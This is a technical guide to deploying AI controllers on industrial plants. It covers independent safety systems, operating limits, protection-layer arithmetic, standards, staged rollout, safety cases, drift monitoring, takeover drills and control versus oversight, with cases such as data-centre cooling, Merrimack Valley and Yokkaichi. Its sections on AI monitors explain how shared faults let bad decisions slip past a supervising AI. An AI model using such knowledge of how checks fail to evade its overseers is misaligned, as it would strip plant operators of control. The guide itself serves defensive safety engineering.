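The last of these safeguards is a safety instrumented system. It has its own sensor, logic and valve or switch, and it acts only when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. In the reactor, it might cut off the feed and open an emergency cooling valve at 105°C, well before the vessel is in danger. This puts the equipment in a safe state, but it also stops production, which the filter and the backup controller are designed to avoid.

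The system is useful because it is separate from the AI. If both use the same thermometer, one fault can disable both. If the system relies on the valve that the AI normally moves, a stuck valve can cause the overheating and also keep the system from stopping it. The AI should have no way to change the trip point or switch the system off. Engineers also have to test the system regularly, because a device that acts once in several years can be broken for months before anyone notices.

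### Google's data-centre cooling and its successors

Google's data centres provide an early industrial example of layered limits. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings. Staff found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, as Swissgrid's staff did years later. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), by Chris Gamble and Jim Gao, describes the successor, which controlled the cooling directly.

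Every five minutes, software in the cloud took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how possible actions would affect energy use, and discarded actions whose predicted effects were too uncertain. It checked the best remaining action against a list of limits that the data centre's staff had set. The local control system then checked the action against its own limits before carrying it out. If the AI still broke a limit, control passed smoothly to a neutral state so that the equipment didn't jolt. Staff could also switch from AI mode back to conventional rules at any time.

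Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, but not all of them are independent. The uncertainty estimate and the cloud's checks, for example, both depend on the same software receiving correct readings. The local check adds more protection because it runs on separate equipment and would still work if the cloud software sent faulty output.

The company chose to keep the limits narrow and accept smaller savings. By the developers' own figures, efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better after nine months, an increase they attribute to more training data. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted Google's earlier claim of a 40% reduction for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

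Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane, then adapted the method to a university's cooling plant and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The AI and a well-tuned conventional controller ran each site on alternate days for three months. The AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

The AI had 59 limits on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings. The software could guarantee the 59 by excluding forbidden settings. The other 24 depended on predictions. For each of about 100,000 candidate settings, the software predicted the future reading, added a margin for uncertainty and discarded the setting if the total exceeded the limit. The AI kept to these 24 limits most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller did, which is a good result for comfort in a building but would be a poor one for a reactor.

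*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this evidence as two field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout. Other developers have gone further since:

- *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues that reported energy savings of 14% to 21% in a working data centre, using a controller trained on recorded data.
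- Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, tested learned controllers in a digital twin, a continuously updated simulation, before using them on a real cooling system. They saved up to 4.09% without breaking the service agreement.
- Phaidra (2026), a supplier, announced an AI agent that sends setpoints to liquid-cooling units as soon as the servers draw more power. By its account, this cut the response delay from minutes to under 10 seconds and made temperature overshoots 75% to 80% smaller.

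The savings aren't comparable, because each study used a different baseline. Phaidra's system shows most clearly why automatic limits matter, since nobody could approve a command within 10 seconds. But not all data-centre companies have moved to direct control. In October 2026, Salivio reported in *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* that the company Aligned was deploying another Phaidra product, which can only read data and give advice, across its sites.

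### The Merrimack Valley explosions

On 13 September 2018, high-pressure gas entered the low-pressure pipes that served homes around Lawrence, Massachusetts. The fires and explosions killed one person, sent 22 to hospital and damaged 131 buildings. Mechanical regulators controlled the pressure without any AI, but an AI controller could fail in the same way.

NTSB's *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019) describes a network in which fourteen stations reduced the gas pressure from about 75 pounds per square inch to about half a pound. Each station had two regulators in a row, so that the second could take over if the first failed. Each regulator measured the pressure in the main through a small pipe called a sensing line and opened to let in more gas when the pressure fell.

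That day a crew was replacing an old cast-iron main with a plastic one. Shortly before 4 p.m. they disconnected the old main, as instructed, but the sensing lines of a station half a mile away were still attached to it. As the pressure in the abandoned pipe dropped, both of the station's regulators opened fully and sent high-pressure gas into the pipes still in use.

The company's control room in Columbus, Ohio, could see the pressure but couldn't close any valves:

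| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3:57 p.m. | The monitoring system records a sudden rise in pressure |
| 4:04 and 4:05 | The first two high-pressure alarms go off |
| 4:06 | The person on duty has acknowledged both alarms and calls a technician |
| 4:11 | The Lawrence fire department receives its first notification |
| 4:16 | The technician reports seeing smoke and explosions |
| 4:30 | A technician at the station hears gas rushing through the regulators and shuts them |

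The person on duty responded within about two minutes, but it took another 24 minutes for anyone to reach the right station and stop the gas. More staff or better training in Columbus could hardly have helped, because the people in the control room had no way to act on what they saw.

Both regulators worked as designed when investigators tested them afterwards, and the station met the federal rules. The NTSB calls this a common mode failure, in which one event defeats both a device and its backup. It had investigated a nearly identical accident in El Paso, Texas, in 1977. After Merrimack Valley, it recommended that federal rules require protection that no single mistake or equipment failure can defeat.

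A better controller wouldn't have helped either, since a learned model with the same two sensing lines would presumably also have opened the valves, perhaps faster. A plausibility check might have detected that the pressure was rising elsewhere in the network while the regulators reacted to a fall. An automatic shut-off valve with its own pressure sensor in the new main could have closed without action by anyone in Columbus. The NTSB lists such valves, along with relief valves, among the precautions the company could have taken during the work.

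### Calculating how much protection the layers give

Safety engineers use layers-of-protection analysis to estimate the benefit of several safeguards. They start with how often something dangerous happens, then multiply that frequency by each independent protection layer's chance of failing. An independent protection layer is a safeguard that works even if the controller and the other safeguards have failed.

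Suppose the reactor's AI sends one dangerous command a year. An alarm alerts the control-room operator, who fails to prevent the harm 1 time in 10. A safety instrumented system fails 1 time in 100. The expected rate of harm is 1 × 1/10 × 1/100 events a year, or one event per 1,000 years.

But a company may count the person as a safeguard only if that person has enough time to act. In the reactor example, the person needed 13.5 minutes and had 12. Without the person, the rate is one event in 100 years, ten times as high as with them. The table shows how other changes affect the result.

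| Case | Calculation | Harmful events |
|---|---|---|
| Person and safety system both count | 1 × 1/10 × 1/100 | 1 in 1,000 years |
| Only the safety system counts | 1 × 1/100 | 1 in 100 years |
| Only the safety system counts, and the AI sends ten dangerous commands a year | 10 × 1/100 | 1 in 10 years |
| A relief valve that fails 1 time in 100 replaces the person | 1 × 1/100 × 1/100 | 1 in 10,000 years |
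| Person and safety system both count, but 1 dangerous command in 200 comes from a fault that defeats both | 1/200, plus about 1/1,000 | 1 in about 170 years |

The last row matters most for AI systems. If a shared fault is behind half a percent of the dangerous commands, harm becomes about six times as frequent. Making the safety system ten times more reliable would barely change this, because the shared fault bypasses it. The company would do better to find and remove the fault, for example by giving the safety system its own thermometer.

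For a similar reason, an alarm from the same AI earns no credit. If a faulty sensor leads the AI to cut the cooling, as in the earlier example, an alarm based on the same reading won't sound. If the model instead wrongly predicts that the reactor will stay cool, the alarm will rely on the same prediction. The alarm may work well on ordinary days, but it is likely to fail when the AI's command is dangerous, and the calculation depends on those moments. An alarm with a separate sensor and separate logic could earn credit, provided the person can respond in time.

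The starting figure of one dangerous command a year should be questioned as much as the others. A system that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, so the figure assumes a very low error rate. A year without any dangerous commands doesn't prove the rate is that low, because a system that averaged three a year would still have a clean year about 5% of the time. The company can get better evidence by counting how often the filter, the backup controller and the safety system step in. If the AI causes the safety system to trip five times in a year, the assumption was wrong, even if nobody was hurt.

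### What the functional-safety standards allow

Functional safety is the engineering of systems that have to act correctly to prevent harm. The main general standard is IEC 61508, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to the process industries. Both require a company to work out what could go wrong, including failures of the control system, and to provide safety functions reliable enough for the risk, but they don't forbid using AI to control a plant.

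The easiest arrangement to justify is an AI that controls the process inside limits, with a conventional safety system behind it. IEC 61511 limits the risk reduction a company can claim for any safeguard in the ordinary control system to a factor of ten, the same threshold HSE uses for alarms. The company therefore can't claim more than that for a filter or backup controller that runs there, however good its mathematics, unless it builds that safeguard to the stricter standard.

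Using AI inside the safety function is much harder to justify. The standards call for engineers to specify what the software must do in each situation and then show that it does, but a learned model has no such specification for most of its behaviour. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at the top three of its four safety levels.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, deals with AI more directly. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. It sorts AI technology into three classes: those engineers can assess with existing safety standards, those that need additional methods, and those for which no adequate methods exist. Because it is a technical report, it offers guidance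 and sets no requirements that a company could certify against.

Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set requirements. The German standards institute DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence*, says that the first part contains requirements for the same three uses and that the project started in February 2025. According to the British standards body BSI, the document applies to all types of AI and covers machine learning in detail, as well as how security threats can affect safety. A buyer whose supplier promises compliance should ask which edition or draft the supplier means.

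Other guidance is stricter about language models. CISA says they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. Because generative AI's output varies, *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* would bar it from acting alone in any control system where failure could have severe consequences. The paper would allow its use in those systems if a person makes the final decision.

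The briefing is less strict about machine learning that always gives the same output for the same input. Repeatability makes a system easier to test but doesn't make it safe. The pressure regulators in Merrimack Valley were entirely predictable and would have opened every time someone disconnected that pipe.

### Using a second AI as the supervisor

If people are too slow to supervise an AI, another AI might do it. Emre Kazim argues for this in a SiliconANGLE opinion article, *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It's time for AI to oversee AI* (2026). Kazim says people can't follow systems that make millions of decisions, so they should set the rules and thresholds and let an independent AI watch for violations and refer serious cases to them. Kazim co-founded an AI governance company, and the article reports no test of the arrangement.

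Kazim is right about the speed, and the article says no AI should monitor itself. But a second AI may share the first one's weaknesses even if a different company built it. Both may read the same sensors, learn from the same plant records or train in the same simulator. If none of those records include a blocked cooling pipe, neither AI will have learned to recognize one.

Suppose the first AI makes 100 bad decisions and the supervisor misses 10% of them. If the two systems' errors are unrelated, 10 bad decisions get through. But if half of the bad decisions come from a cause that also makes the supervisor miss them, all 50 get through, plus 5 of the other 50. The supervisor's miss rate is then 55%, but it would still be 10% in a test that used only unrelated errors.

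The experiments by Luo and colleagues probably include an example of this problem. Their software used several neural networks and treated disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. But the conventional controller had run the plant in a very uniform way, so the records showed few different actions. Networks trained on those records often predicted energy use from the other readings alone. Because all the networks were trained on the same data, their predictions could have agreed even if they shared this flaw. The team found the flaw by changing an action and comparing the effect on the predictions with what engineers expected.

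A digital twin can have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues use theirs both to train controllers and to evaluate them before use. If the twin underestimates how fast a room heats up, a controller trained on it will learn to cool too little and then pass the evaluation. Their design also includes real-time sensor updates and expert verification, which may catch some of these errors. Testing the controller in a second simulator, built by someone else from different data, would be a stronger check.

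For physical equipment, a second AI is most useful in addition to the fixed safeguards. It could look for unusual patterns that no simple rule covers, or choose which 100 of 2,000 decisions a person should see. It could also be allowed to stop the first AI, but not to approve anything that a fixed limit forbids. If stopping is safe, its mistakes would then reduce production somewhat but would not make the plant less safe. The company should not count the second AI in the protection calculation until it has tested that AI with faults that affect both systems, such as a failed shared sensor.

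### What limits cost

Every automatic safeguard sometimes acts when it shouldn't. If a monitor checks the reactor every five minutes and wrongly stops it once in 10,000 checks, it causes about ten needless shutdowns a year. If each shutdown lasts six hours, the plant loses more than two and a half days of production a year. Restarting can also be dangerous, because people have to do unusual work on equipment that is heating up or filling. CISA warns that false alarms from AI distract the people on duty and can lead to unnecessary downtime.

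Adding sensors can reduce the problem. Suppose each of three thermometers gives a false high reading about once a year. A system that trips on any single high reading would stop the reactor needlessly about three times a year. A system that trips only when two of the three agree would rarely do so, and it could still trip if one thermometer failed to show a real rise. But three thermometers of the same make, installed in the same place, can all fail for the same reason.

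Limits also reduce the savings that justified the AI. The cheapest way to run a process is often close to a limit, so an optimiser tends to push towards it. In the runtime-assurance example, switching at 80°C instead of 92°C would keep the AI out of the 12-degree range where it might have saved the most energy. A company under pressure to improve its results may then loosen the limits a little at a time. It should require the same engineering review for a looser limit as for the original one, and shouldn't treat a year without incidents as sufficient evidence that the looser limit is safe.

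When a system has too many limits, they can conflict. At the sites Luo and colleagues studied, the limits sometimes ruled out every possible action, and engineers had to work out with the building's managers which limits were necessary. Some limits were so tight that the conventional controller broke them too. The company should decide in advance what the system does when no action satisfies every limit. Otherwise, the software may break whichever limit is easiest to break.

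The hardest hazards to guard against are the ones nobody wrote down, because a filter enforces only the limits it is given. The building managers could judge whether a situation was acceptable when they saw it, but they found it very difficult to list every unacceptable situation in advance. If nobody limits how often a pump starts, for example, an AI could wear it out while staying within every temperature and pressure limit.

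In 2015, the gas company in Massachusetts warned staff that a broken or isolated sensing line could cause a catastrophic rise in pressure, and it required specialists to be consulted about any digging within 25 feet of a regulator station. The rule didn't apply to the crew in 2018 because they were working more than 2,000 feet away. The company had anticipated that a digger might hit a sensing line, but not that someone might disconnect the pipe whose pressure the line measured.

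To cover unknown hazards, the company can limit the envelope to conditions that engineers have tried in a simulator or seen in operation, and have the fallback take over in all others. This would catch an unusually hot day or an unfamiliar mix of chemicals, but it wouldn't have caught the problem in Merrimack Valley, where every reading looked normal until the crew closed the valves. The company therefore also needs a rule that the site withdraws the AI before anyone moves a pipe, valve or sensor the AI depends on, and restores it only after someone has checked that each sensor still measures the right thing.

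## Introducing the system in stages and keeping people able to take over

Limits and independent safety systems restrict the harm an AI system's mistakes can do, but they don't show how often it will make them. The operating company has to find that out on its own equipment, most safely by handing over control in stages. It must also be able to take back control at any stage, so its staff still have to know how to run the process.

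### Five stages

The table applies the stages to the reactor from earlier sections, where the AI adjusts the cooling water every five minutes. The numbers are examples. A company should write down its own numbers before it starts, because a team that has worked on a project for a year will be tempted to accept whatever results it gets.

| Stage | What the AI does | What the company must show before moving on | What sends the system back |
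|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Controls a simulated reactor | The AI stays within its limits in normal running and in every fault on the engineers' list, and they can explain its moves | A move nobody can explain, or a simulator that can't reproduce past plant records |
| Running alongside | Reads live data and records what it would have done | In three months, no proposal would have been dangerous, and staff can account for the largest differences from their own choices | A dangerous proposal |
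| Advisory mode | Recommends settings, which control-room operators enter by hand | The reactor runs at least as well as before, and reviewers catch enough of the inserted faults | Staff reject more than 1 recommendation in 20, or accept dangerous ones |
| Closed-loop mode, narrow limits | Sets the flow between 48 and 52 litres a minute, at first only on day shifts | The AI causes no safety trips, and every crew has taken over within the time limit | A trip the AI caused, or a failed takeover |
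| Closed-loop mode, wider limits | Sets the flow between 45 and 55, then between 40 and 60, at all hours | The same results again for each new range | The same events as in the previous stage |

A system that fails should go back to the stage that could have revealed the problem, even if that stage is several steps back. If the AI mishandles a sticking valve because valves in the simulator never stick, engineers should correct the simulator and start again from there.

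Running the AI alongside the process is safe, but it can't show how the process responds to the AI's decisions. If the AI proposes 45 litres a minute and the staff stay at 50, the next temperature reading shows the effect of 50. A mistake that would have grown over ten decisions may look like a single odd proposal. In advisory mode, the process responds only to recommendations that a person has accepted. The first weeks of closed-loop mode are therefore still a test, and an engineer who knows the AI should be in the control room.

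CISA advises companies to test the AI first on equipment built for testing, and to make the tests gradually more realistic, for example by including real control hardware, before they try it in production. Luo and colleagues had no good simulator for the cooling plants they controlled, so their AI had to learn from the working equipment, which produced only about 300 data points a day. They could do this because the buildings tolerated small violations of some limits. A company with a hazardous process and no good simulator should probably stop at advisory mode.

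### The rollout at Yokkaichi

The butadiene tower at Yokkaichi went through most of these stages. Control Global reported that Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference that the company did not want to replace conventional controllers that worked well. The company looked for a process that still needed frequent manual work and had a clear objective and useful data. This choice made the trial safer, because the staff already ran the two valves by hand and could go back to doing so.

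The project began in August 2020, when JSR owned the site. According to Yokogawa (2022), once the AI had learned on a simulator, the two companies gave it past operating data and checked whether its control was stable and what it did when problems occurred. They then gave it live data and checked whether control was stable, whether the product met its specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the AI's instructions. Before moving from advisory mode to closed-loop mode, the companies also planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned.

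No one took over manually during the 35 days of closed-loop control that followed, but the operators were not always at ease. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's production team recalls several phone calls from control-room operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. They were able to stop it but were evidently unsure whether they were allowed to, which a drill could have settled beforehand. The team says the operators are now comfortable with the system.

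The AI keeps the liquid level within 5% of its target, and the staff would like to reach 2%. They also hope to use the AI in the polymerization plant downstream, and expect this to be difficult. Because that plant runs a different process, the AI should start again from simulation there.

Other companies can copy the order of these steps but not the standards, because the published accounts don't give numerical pass marks or the share of recommendations that operators rejected.

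### How much a clean record proves

If each decision independently has a probability p of being dangerous, the chance of n safe decisions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n decisions without a dangerous one, the company can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

The company needs 30,000 decisions without a dangerous one to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 is dangerous. At one decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, that takes about 104 days. If one dangerous decision occurs, the company needs about 47,400 decisions in total, or 165 days. The protection calculation in the previous section assumed one dangerous command a year, which is about 1 in 105,000. Supporting that figure would take three years without a dangerous command.

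The same rule applies to Yokkaichi. Thirty-five days without a manual takeover are consistent with a true rate of one takeover every 12 days. ENEOS Materials reports more than four years without problems caused by the model, which is consistent with one problem every 16 months. This is a good record for a system whose failure would normally mean adjusting two valves by hand, but it would be weak evidence for a system whose failure could cause an explosion.

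The rule also works only if the decisions are independent, but decisions five minutes apart usually aren't, because the weather, the raw material and the condition of the sensors hardly change between them. If conditions change only every two hours, 104 days contain about 1,250 separate situations, and the company has shown only that the AI fails in fewer than about 1 in 400 of them.

This matters most for rare conditions. An AI might handle everything well except one two-hour storm a year, when all 24 of its decisions are dangerous. Its overall rate of dangerous decisions would be about 1 in 4,400, more than twice the rate the test was meant to rule out. If the storm is equally likely at any time of year, a 104-day trial would have a 71% chance of missing it and finding nothing wrong.

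Averages can hide milder versions of the same problem. In the trials by Luo and colleagues, the AI saved less energy in hot weather and under heavy load, perhaps because equipment running near its maximum leaves it fewer choices. Each of the two trials lasted only three months, while the seasons were changing.

Extending a trial is a slow way to learn how the AI handles storms. Engineers can run a thousand simulated storms, although the results depend on how realistic the simulator is. They can also replay records of past upsets, as the companies at Yokkaichi did, or keep the AI in advisory mode through the first real storm. Until they have evidence from at least one of these methods, the AI's operating envelope should exclude storms.

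### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. It divides a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The main claim should name the use and the version, because "the cooling AI is safe" is too vague to check. A reviewer can check, for example, the claim that version 3 may set the flow between 40 and 60 litres a minute, at up to 80% of full production, without making overheating more likely than once in 1,000 years.

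| Supporting claim | Evidence | What a reviewer should ask |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can't set the flow outside its range | Engineers sent forbidden commands, and the plant's controller rejected them | Did they repeat the test after the last software change? |
| Fewer than 1 decision in 10,000 is dangerous | 30,000 clean decisions | Did the period include a heat wave, a start-up and a sensor failure? |
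| If the AI fails, a separate system stops the reaction | Test records for the trip and the valve | Do the two systems share a sensor, a valve or a power supply? |
| People can run the reactor without the AI | Drill results | Did the night crew take part, and did anyone warn them? |

Japan has guidelines for this kind of assessment in plants. A summary published by the country's fire agency, FDMA, describes three levels of quality. Roughly, "quality in use" is what the whole system should achieve, "external quality" is what the learned model must do for that to happen, and "internal quality" is how well its developers built it. In the reactor, the aim might be to prevent overheating. The model would then have to predict the temperature to within 1°C, and its training data would have to include hot days. A reviewer can check how each level supports the one above and look for gaps, such as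 an accurate model whose training data includes no hot days.

FDMA's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability* describes a 2021 update that connects the AI assessment to hazard studies plants already carry out. One is HAZOP, in which a team works through the process and asks what would happen if, for example, a flow were too high, too low or reversed. HAZOP is a good place to start because the team can add "the AI sets the wrong flow" to its list of causes. The update also includes seven completed examples of the records a company should keep.

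The reviewer should not depend on the project's success. According to Yokogawa, the people who led the Yokkaichi project at the two companies had earlier served together on a government committee that wrote AI reliability guidelines for plants. That suggests they knew the subject well, but it also means they were applying their own guidance to their own project, and an outside engineer might have asked different questions.

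Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) examined the loss of a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but it missed the hazard that probably caused the fire. Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. A reviewer should look for signs that the people who prepared a safety case tried to prove themselves wrong, such as failed tests, unresolved objections and hazards they found late. If there are none, they probably didn't search hard enough.

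### Monitoring for drift

Even a well-tested model can become less accurate as the process or its data move away from what it was trained on, which engineers call drift. Drift can be gradual, as in the cooling plants that Luo and colleagues studied, where mineral deposits and dirt reduced the chillers' performance over months or years. It can also be sudden. Cleaning a heat exchanger immediately restores its efficiency, so repairs can reduce a model's accuracy as much as wear does.

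Operators can detect drift by comparing the model's predictions with what happens. Suppose the reactor model's daily average error normally varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2°C. An alert at 0.6°C, or three standard deviations, would give a false alarm about once a year. But if the error grew by 0.05°C a week, the alert might take up to 12 weeks to trigger. Comparing the average error over the latest 30 days with the average from the approval period should reveal this drift within five or six weeks.

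Prediction errors reveal nothing if a sensor and the model drift together, so the company should also watch how often the safeguards intervene and whether independent measurements still agree. Each signal needs a threshold and a response that the company has chosen in advance:

| Signal | Example threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Daily prediction error | More than 0.6°C | An engineer investigates that day |
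| Commands that the safety filter changes | More than 5 in a day | The system returns to advisory mode |
| Readings outside the range in the training data | For 10 minutes | The fallback takes over |
| A safety trip that the AI caused | One | The fallback runs the reactor until engineers find the cause |

Software should withdraw the AI when a reading crosses an urgent threshold, since a manager under pressure to meet a production target may want to wait another hour. Staff should still be free to withdraw the AI earlier. A return to normal readings isn't enough reason to restore it. Someone should first find out why the threshold was crossed and record which stage the AI will restart from.

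### Approving updates

When a company replaces a model, some of the evidence for the old one no longer applies. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement about Yokkaichi lists as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown. But its customer story reports that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after that shutdown. Both may be true if the old model would have kept working but the team replaced it anyway. In that case, the 35-day record is evidence about the old version, and the year-long record is mostly evidence about the new one.

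Frequent retraining makes this worse. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day. If a company did that during a 104-day trial, its 30,000 clean decisions would come from 104 models, each of which made only 288. Successive models probably differ little, so the trial would still provide some evidence about the retraining procedure. But one day of bad sensor data could produce a model unlike the others. A company that retrains daily therefore needs automatic tests that each new model must pass before it controls anything. Luo's team had a suitable test, which checked whether changing one setting, such as a chiller's target temperature, changed the model's predicted energy use as engineers expected.

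For less frequent updates, the amount of testing can depend on the change:

- If the supplier has only changed a display, ordinary software tests and a check by the people who use it may be enough.
- If engineers have retrained the model with the same sensors and limits, they should repeat all the simulator tests and run the new version alongside the old one for, say, two weeks. That gives about 4,000 pairs of decisions, and an engineer can examine the 50 pairs that differ most.
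- If the update adds a sensor or a new type of action, or if the plant itself has changed, the system should start again from simulation.

The supplier shouldn't be able to install an update remotely without the operating company's approval. CISA recommends contracts that let the customer switch off AI features, and it wants suppliers to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice. The company should also keep the previous version ready to use. Staff at Yokkaichi say they can go straight back to their current model if the one they are developing doesn't work. Keeping the old model is sensible as long as the plant hasn't changed so much that the model no longer fits it.

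### Whether the fallback works

An emergency plan may say that staff will switch to manual control if the AI fails. Rehearsing the switch teaches staff which events call for it and who may order it, and shows how long a normal crew takes with the equipment they would actually have. An unrehearsed plan may depend on a control panel nobody has used for three years, an engineer who has retired, or even a screen that relies on the AI.

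In May 2021, the American company Colonial shut down its fuel pipeline for several days after a ransomware attack. *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually*, by the law firm Vinson & Elkins, reports that a year later the federal pipeline regulator, PHMSA, proposed a fine of $846,300 because Colonial had no adequate plan for manual operation. The firm objected that no federal standard defines how ready a company must be to run a complex pipeline by hand. The legal objection is reasonable, but it also means that a pipeline company has to decide for itself how much preparation is enough.

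North American grid companies have a standard with set time limits for a similar problem, the loss of a control centre. NERC's *EOP-008-2* requires procedures that state who decides to use the backup, and it allows at most two hours to get the backup fully working. An earlier version, *EOP-008-1*, requires a yearly test in which the company records how long the switch to the backup took and then runs on it for at least two continuous hours. These rules concern buildings, data and communications rather than AI, and two hours would be far too slow for the reactor, but a plan for losing an AI also needs a named decision-maker, a time limit and a measured result.

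### How people lose manual skill

Bainbridge warned in 1983 that experienced operators who spend years monitoring an automated process may lose their skill at running it by hand. The first people to supervise an automated plant learned by running it manually, but their successors won't have had that practice. Yokkaichi may be reaching this point, since anyone who joined the control room after early 2022 has probably rarely, if ever, had to adjust the two valves every 15 minutes for a whole shift.

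CISA lists skill erosion among the risks of industrial AI but gives no measurements. Better evidence comes from other fields. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments.

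*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, suggests that diagnostic skill can fade quickly. At four Polish clinics, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload between the two periods could explain part of the fall.

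Neither group ran a chemical plant, but the results suggest which skills operators should practise. A control-room operator will probably remember how to move a valve, but is more likely to forget how the tower behaves on a cold night or which reading first shows a problem. CISA suggests training people to check the AI against other evidence, including vibration, temperature and their own senses.

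Regular manual operation is the simplest way to keep these skills, though it gives up some of the AI's steam savings. The AI at Yokkaichi uses 40% less steam than manual control, so an hour of manual control uses about 67% more than an hour with the AI. If ten people each ran the tower by hand for one eight-hour shift a month, it would be under manual control 11% of the time and use about 7% more steam than with the AI alone, so the company would keep most of the savings.

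### A takeover drill

Practice shifts maintain skill in normal conditions, while a drill tests whether a crew can take over unexpectedly. For the reactor, the company might specify one like this:

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Without warning, the drill leader tells the crew that the AI's temperature readings are unreliable |
| Named authority | The control-room operator on duty switches the AI off without asking anyone |
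| Time limit | The AI is off within 1 minute, and the temperature is steady within 10 |
| Duration | The crew runs the reactor without the AI for four hours |
| Measured result | Both times, the largest temperature error, missed alarms and calls for help |
| If the crew fails | The AI stays in advisory mode on that crew's shifts until they pass, which also gives them practice |

This drill tests whether the crew can run the reactor for the hours or days it may take to repair the AI. It doesn't test the first minutes of a dangerous fault, when people may be too slow and automatic protection has to act.

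In their trials, Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours of data after each change of controller because the equipment still showed the effects of the previous one. A half-hour drill would likewise mostly test the crew under conditions the AI had left behind, whereas after four hours the crew is dealing with the results of its own decisions.

The measurements from a drill matter more than whether the crew passed. If five crews each pass one drill, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%. A crew that takes 9 of the 10 minutes allowed has passed, but it may fail in worse conditions. Managers should also watch for drill times that get longer each year, even while every crew still passes.

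Crews should practise dangerous situations on a simulator. A drill on the real reactor should take place in stable conditions with the safety system active, and the leader should stop the drill if the temperature approaches a limit. The AI should not resume control automatically when the drill ends, because the crew also needs to practise checking that it is safe to give control back to the AI.

### When nobody can run the process by hand

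Manual operation is often unrealistic in a process designed around automation. The data-centre cooling described in the previous section responds within 10 seconds, too fast for even a well-trained person to replace it. Slower processes can be too numerous to run by hand. If an AI controls 40 processes that each need a two-minute adjustment every 15 minutes, running them manually takes 80 minutes of work in each 15-minute period. That requires at least six people, before allowing for alarms or breaks. A crew of two could keep 14 of the 40 processes running.

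But a fallback doesn't have to match what the AI does. Conventional controllers can take over at higher cost, as they did every other day in Luo's trials. The plant can run at half capacity, where mistakes develop more slowly. The crew of two can run the 14 most important processes and shut down the other 26 in an order they have practised. Stopping can protect people nearby but disrupt everyone who depends on the service. Colonial's shutdown caused no spill, but it disrupted fuel supplies.

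Each of these options needs equipment and people that seem unnecessary when the AI works well. After the AI has run well for two years, a manager may propose removing the old controllers or cutting the night crew from four people to two. Before approving either proposal, the company should treat it as a change to the safety case and repeat the takeover drill without the old controllers or with the smaller crew.

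The objection is strongest when people can neither run the process without the AI nor stop it safely, and no simpler controller can hold it steady. The AI is then a safety function, and functional-safety standards make it very hard to justify using a learned model as one. The company should find this out during design, when it can still add a storage tank, a second cooling supply or a slower operating mode so that people can bring the process to a safe state.

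## Recording decisions and reviewing them afterwards

Once an AI system is in closed-loop mode, people see many of its decisions only after the equipment has carried them out, if at all. Reviewing a decision at that point is too late to prevent any harm it caused, but the reviewer knows how the decision turned out, has time to study it, and can compare it with thousands of others.

A shift manager who sees port software send one small ship to a distant berth has no reason to object. Someone reading three months of records may find that the software does this whenever a certain crane's position sensor fails, and that the trucks then wait 20 minutes longer. The company can then repair the sensor and change the rule. Swissgrid's staff do similar work when they check and categorise the reserve power that the autopilot has activated.

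A bad outcome that follows a decision may not have been caused by it. Long truck queues may follow late berth changes because the changes cause them, or because the software makes late changes mostly on days when the port already has problems. Comparing days with similar traffic helps separate these explanations, and alternating the AI with a conventional controller, as Luo's team did, helps more. Records also don't contain the results of choices the AI never made. If it never uses berth 7, reviewers can't tell from the records whether berth 7 would have been better.

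### Control and oversight

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight, which laws and company policies often both call "human oversight". Control aims to prevent failures before or during an operation, for example through operating envelopes, safety filters and prior approval. Oversight works through policy and later scrutiny, such as audits, accident reports and after-the-fact review. A veto combines the two, because the person watching provides oversight and uses control to step in.

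Control can stop a particular accident, but only if engineers have set the right limits beforehand or a person can judge the situation in time. Oversight can reveal problems that nobody foresaw, if someone detects the failure. It can also give managers a reason to prevent failures and warn other companies. But it prevents the next accident only if it leads to some form of control. If a review finds that the AI cuts a reactor's cooling too far in hot weather, the reactor is no safer until an engineer raises the minimum coolant flow.

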